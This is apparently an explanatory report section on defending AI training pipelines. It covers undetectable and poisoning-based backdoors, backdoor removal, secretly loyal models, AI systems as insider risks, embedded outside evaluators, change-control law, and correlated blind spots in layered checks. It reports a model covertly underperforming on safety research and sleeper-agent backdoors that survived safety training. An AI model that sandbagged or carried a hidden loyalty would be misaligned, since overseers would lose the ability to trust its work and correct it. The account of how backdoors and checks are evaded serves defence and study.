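Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector. In their scenario, a client such as a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that outputs 1 or −1. The company returns a backdoored classifier *h* and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any input *x* slightly into an input *x*′ for which *h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*), for example to get a rejected loan application approved.

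In the paper, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper's two main theorems differ in what information the detector is given.

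In the black-box version, the detector can only submit inputs and see the answers. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that such a detector cannot find. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that someone without the key cannot use examples of altered inputs to make new ones. The construction adds a check for a valid digital signature to the model, and it does not hide this check from someone who examines the model's code or weights.

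In the white-box version, the detector sees the complete model, including its weights, and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on similar problems. The theorem holds for any data distribution, but only for a training method called Random Fourier Features, which produces classifiers of this form:

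*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)))

The method chooses the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and trains only the output weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer can follow it exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. For inputs with *d* coordinates and any ε > 0, the trainer can then reverse an answer by changing about *d*^ε coordinates, or about ten when *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.25. The paper gives a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, under a different assumption, about the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

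The white-box theorem does not cover large language models, which have many layers and whose developers train nearly all the weights. The researchers left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, but a data vendor does not control them. The paper suggests that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable with existing methods such as spectral signatures.

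Kaneko proved a related limit on poisoned data in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Suppose an attacker can install a backdoor only by labelling examples according to whether they contain the trigger. If training on those examples produces a model that recognizes new triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes them too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

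Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models detected it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the trigger depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, neither set of models did better than chance, so the backdoor did not work.

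The result concerns reconstructing the trigger of a known backdoor, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples, which an outsider may have no way to get. A developer that had kept the vendor's batch and identified the poisoned examples in it would have the same examples the attacker used.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove backdoors from a model without first checking whether it has any. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

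Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 47, and uses the program to compute 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The correct answers are 67 and 83, which add up to 150, or 50 modulo 100. All three calculations are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong.

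The researchers proved that similar methods work on classifiers and other predictors when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. If the answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the method can produce an entire clean model. If they are close to a linear or polynomial function, it can correct the model's answers one input at a time. The guarantees rest on assumptions about the correct answers, not the suspect model, and the methods don't require access to its weights.

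Nobody has shown that the answers people want from a chatbot have such a structure, so the proofs do not provide a way to clean a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors from sleeper agents, and one kind made them harder to detect. A newer method, which disturbs a model's activations during training, removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains.

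Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the suspect data also removes a backdoor without anyone having to find it, if both the checkpoint and the new training data are clean.

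## Who approves a change, and who can stop it

Checks on data, behaviour and model internals only produce evidence, and someone still has to decide whether a change goes ahead. The hardest case is when that person wants the change to cause harm.

### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the leading machine learning conference ICML 2026, deals with this case. A secretly loyal model covertly serves an actor that the paper calls its "principal". The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor.

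An executive is unusually well placed to make such a change, because someone who appoints the reviewers, sets their deadlines and grants exceptions to the rules doesn't need to steal a credential. An open loyalty, such as a published rule that a model must favour its owner's products, is less of a problem because customers and governments can object to it. The paper calls for technical research on secret loyalties because public scrutiny and market pressure can't correct a loyalty nobody has noticed.

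In experiments, Lamerton and Roger trained secret loyalties into test models of three sizes. Their text-only audits rarely exposed a loyalty, though they did somewhat better when the auditors knew who the principal was. Monitoring the training data worked much better and reliably identified the poisoned samples. That result is encouraging for a developer worried about a vendor or a junior employee, but less so if the person responsible also controls the data monitoring. Draganov and colleagues' filters also did worse on other poisoned datasets.

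The paper's other evidence is a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody instilled a loyalty. The case still shows that a commercial model can give one person's views special weight without its maker announcing it, although users noticed within days because they could see the searches.

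Neither piece of evidence shows that anyone can currently give a leading model a broad loyalty. The test models took particular actions in particular situations. According to the paper, it is an open question whether current methods could produce a model that looks for its own opportunities and chooses its own actions. Training a model to be loyal might also change its unrelated behaviour, as training on insecure code did, and this could reveal the loyalty. A loyal model can do serious harm only if people trust it with serious work, though they are trusting models with more of it each year.

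A secret loyalty has to favour somebody, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with other hidden faults. The paper proposes testing a list of likely principals against matched controls. For example, a tester could ask a model to review a suspicious payment to the company's chief executive, then the same payment to an invented person. If the model approves 40 of 100 payments to the executive and 10 of 100 to the stranger, the model needs investigating. With 30 possible principals and 100 situations for each, each paired with a control, the test would take 6,000 conversations. It would miss a loyalty to someone who isn't on the list, or one that appears only after an unlikely trigger.

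The paper also recommends that developers restrict executives' access to training systems as strictly as anyone else's. It advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the model's developer. A person who can alter a model in training may also be able to alter the company's own monitor.

### AI models as contributors

AI models now write training data and code, so they too make approved changes. Banerjee and Aarne list human insiders and misaligned AI models as separate threats, but say both have direct access to training infrastructure and data. An employee who is caught risks prosecution, whereas a model risks retraining, modification or decommissioning. Employers rely partly on deterrence to prevent sabotage by staff, and nobody knows how well deterrence would work on a model.

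*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* explicitly compares AI systems with employees. Much of the ordinary advice on insider risk also applies to AI agents. A developer can give each agent its own account, grant it only the permissions its task requires, and have someone else review its work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

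The comparison is weakest for colleagues. Two employees have different habits and loyalties, but a company may use copies of one model to write a change, review it and test the result. If the model has a fault, all three copies have it. Having another company's model review the change should help, although models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses.

The number of changes to review is also a problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes concern about a finding that Anthropic has used AI to speed up model development significantly. If AI agents produce ten times as many changes and the number of human reviewers stays the same, each change gets a tenth of the attention. Reviewers can reserve close reading for the riskiest changes, but then they depend on the person or system that ranks the risks.

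### Powers to approve and to refuse

Separation of duties, which Clark and Wilson required for company ledgers, is easy to enforce in software. A code server can refuse any change whose only approval comes from the person who wrote it. The manager who chose the vendor and has a training deadline should not also accept the vendor's batch of 52,000 examples. The rule does little good if the person who accepts the batch works for that manager.

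Two-person approval forces a lone insider to recruit or deceive someone else. It also catches mistakes, provided both people examine the change itself. If each reviewer independently misses 30 per cent of harmful changes, both will miss 9 per cent, but the figure stays close to 30 per cent if the second reviewer reads only the first one's summary. A simple remedy is to have both record a verdict before either sees the other's.

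Developers can also set the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results. Suppose an update improves nothing, and the team runs 20 independent measurements, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one apparent improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A team that chooses its criteria afterwards can therefore usually find a reason to release. With GPT-4o, a rule set in advance, such as a week's delay if two testers were uneasy, would have settled the matter before the favourable A/B results arrived.

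Someone also needs the power to halt a release. This works best if a named person can stop a change on suspicion alone, and if restarting it takes more people than stopping it. That person's pay and job should not depend on the team that wants the release. If executives can overrule the decision, they should have to give the board a written reason. These rules would not stop a determined owner who also controls the board, but more people would know that something unusual had happened.

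A tamper-evident log makes it harder to hide such a decision later. Let *e*ᵢ be entry *i* and *H* a hash function. The log stores with each entry the value

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Changing entry 40 of 100 changes *h*₄₀ and every value after it. Someone with full control of the log could recompute all 61 values and produce a consistent false history. But if an outside body had received the original *h*₁₀₀ on the day, the false history would not match it. The log still can't show that an entry was misleading from the start.

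### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator doesn't report to the executive who wants a change approved. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late because some of the worst harm could happen while a company is using a model internally. Much also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing a model.

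In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of six from the nonprofit METR had started work. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

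A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its terms are not comparable to employee-level access. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
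| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions of non-public information, and nothing about internal-only models |

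Two of these assessments apply directly to approved changes. One question in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either team might notice a bad reward signal before a model trained on it reached the public.

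METR's earlier work shows that outside reviewers can find problems a company's own approvers miss. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the evidence in the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". This error was easy to correct, but everyone who approved the report had missed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

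Readers can't always check such conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping rival developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, which seems broader than the categories it announced in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Evaluators can at least disclose when a redaction weakens their case. METR may say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, and Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

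Access to employees matters in the hardest case, where an executive's secret instruction might appear in no dataset but be known to two or three engineers. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who has not been pre-approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

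Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation and lacks the legal powers a bank examiner can rely on. But Gyges wrote before the October terms, and an evaluator that can publish without a veto has some influence, since a bad report or an abrupt end to its access would be public.

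Funding is another weakness. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see. Expertise may be as scarce as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the need for skilled evaluators and repeatable tests.

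Transluce can escalate a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but its published terms give it no power to stop a release. For now, evaluators like Transluce can expose a harmful approved change but must rely on someone else to stop it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to make their findings harder to ignore. The developer would state specific safety claims, and the evaluator would try to verify or falsify each one. A company that had publicly claimed its training did not reward deception would find it awkward to release the model after an evaluator had shown that it did.

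### Legal rules for changes

Regulators in other fields have had to decide which changes need new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

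Suppose a device detects strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the device still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a fixed test set. A version that finds only 90 per cent can't be released, even if it is much faster. This is like fixing acceptance criteria in advance, except that the company can't relax them by itself. The plan still depends on good tests. If nobody thought to include children's scans, a version that had become worse at reading them would pass.

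The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If tests miss that a fine-tune has made the system discriminatory, the provider may not realize that the change counts as substantial and requires a new assessment.

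The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. Another article sets quality standards for the data, which would cover carelessly prepared data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

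Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning the first Apertus model on 52,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use about 0.00035 per cent of that original amount. The threshold reasonably spares small companies paperwork, but the amount of computing is a poor predictor of harm, as the experiments with a few hundred poisoned examples showed.

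Banks have the longest experience of reviewing models. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance calling for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are independent of a model's developers, understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. These reviewers examine the reasoning and data behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks can eventually count how many borrowers defaulted, but AI developers have no similar count of how often a model subtly favoured somebody, so their reviewers' independence and influence matter even more.

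In the United States, the largest AI developers have so far accepted voluntary commitments. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards.

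### Three checks with the same blind spot

Suppose a developer puts every change through three checks: people read a sample of the data, an AI judge screens all of it, and a set of tests compares the new model with the old one. Each check misses half of harmful changes. If the misses are independent, all three will miss

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5 per cent. Three mediocre checks together would then be quite a good one.

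But suppose 40 per cent of harmful changes are of a kind that none of the three can detect, such as a backdoor in innocent-looking data whose trigger the tests never supply. Each check still misses half of all harmful changes, so it must miss one in six of the remaining 60 per cent, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. The share that all three miss is

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³ ≈ 0.403

or about 40 per cent. The developer would see the same record for each individual check in both cases, yet more than three times as many harmful changes would get through.

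Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would barely help, lowering the share of harmful changes that pass every check from 40.3 to about 40.0 per cent. Replacing one of the three with a check that misses half of all harmful changes, independently of the others, would lower the share to (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/36) × 0.5, or about 21 per cent. Even adding a check that misses 80 per cent of harmful changes would lower the original 40.3 per cent to about 32, if its misses were independent.

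Checks are more likely to catch different problems if they use different evidence. Reading data, questioning the model and comparing its activations can each expose something the others can't. But two teams that share a manager, a deadline and the vendor's description of the batch may overlook the same thing. Checking at different times can also help, since a monitor in the running service may detect a trigger that never came up in testing. For a secret loyalty, it is most important that at least one check be outside the principal's control.

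A developer can measure the overlap in what the checks miss by planting harmful changes in a test environment. Suppose it puts 20 through the three checks, and each check misses ten. If the misses were independent, about two or three changes would get past all three. If eight do, the checks probably share a blind spot, and reading those eight should suggest what kind of check is missing. The result depends on how varied the planted changes are, so someone other than the designers of the checks should choose them.

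Every check also delays some harmless changes. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a year, of which four are harmful, and each of the three checks independently raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless ones. At least one check will then hold up about 14 harmless changes. If each is held up for three days, the delays will total about 41 days, and the checks will catch two or three of the four harmful changes. If the independent check replaced one of the three, they would catch about three harmful changes, and the delay wouldn't increase if the new check had the same false alarm rate.

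Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the change. CrowdStrike sends out detection files quickly because customers are exposed to new attacks until the files arrive. A provider can usually restore an earlier version of a hosted model within a day or so, and it makes sense to let one person order that without waiting for the full set of checks. The longest wait is easiest to justify before releasing a model's weights for download, because nobody can take them back.
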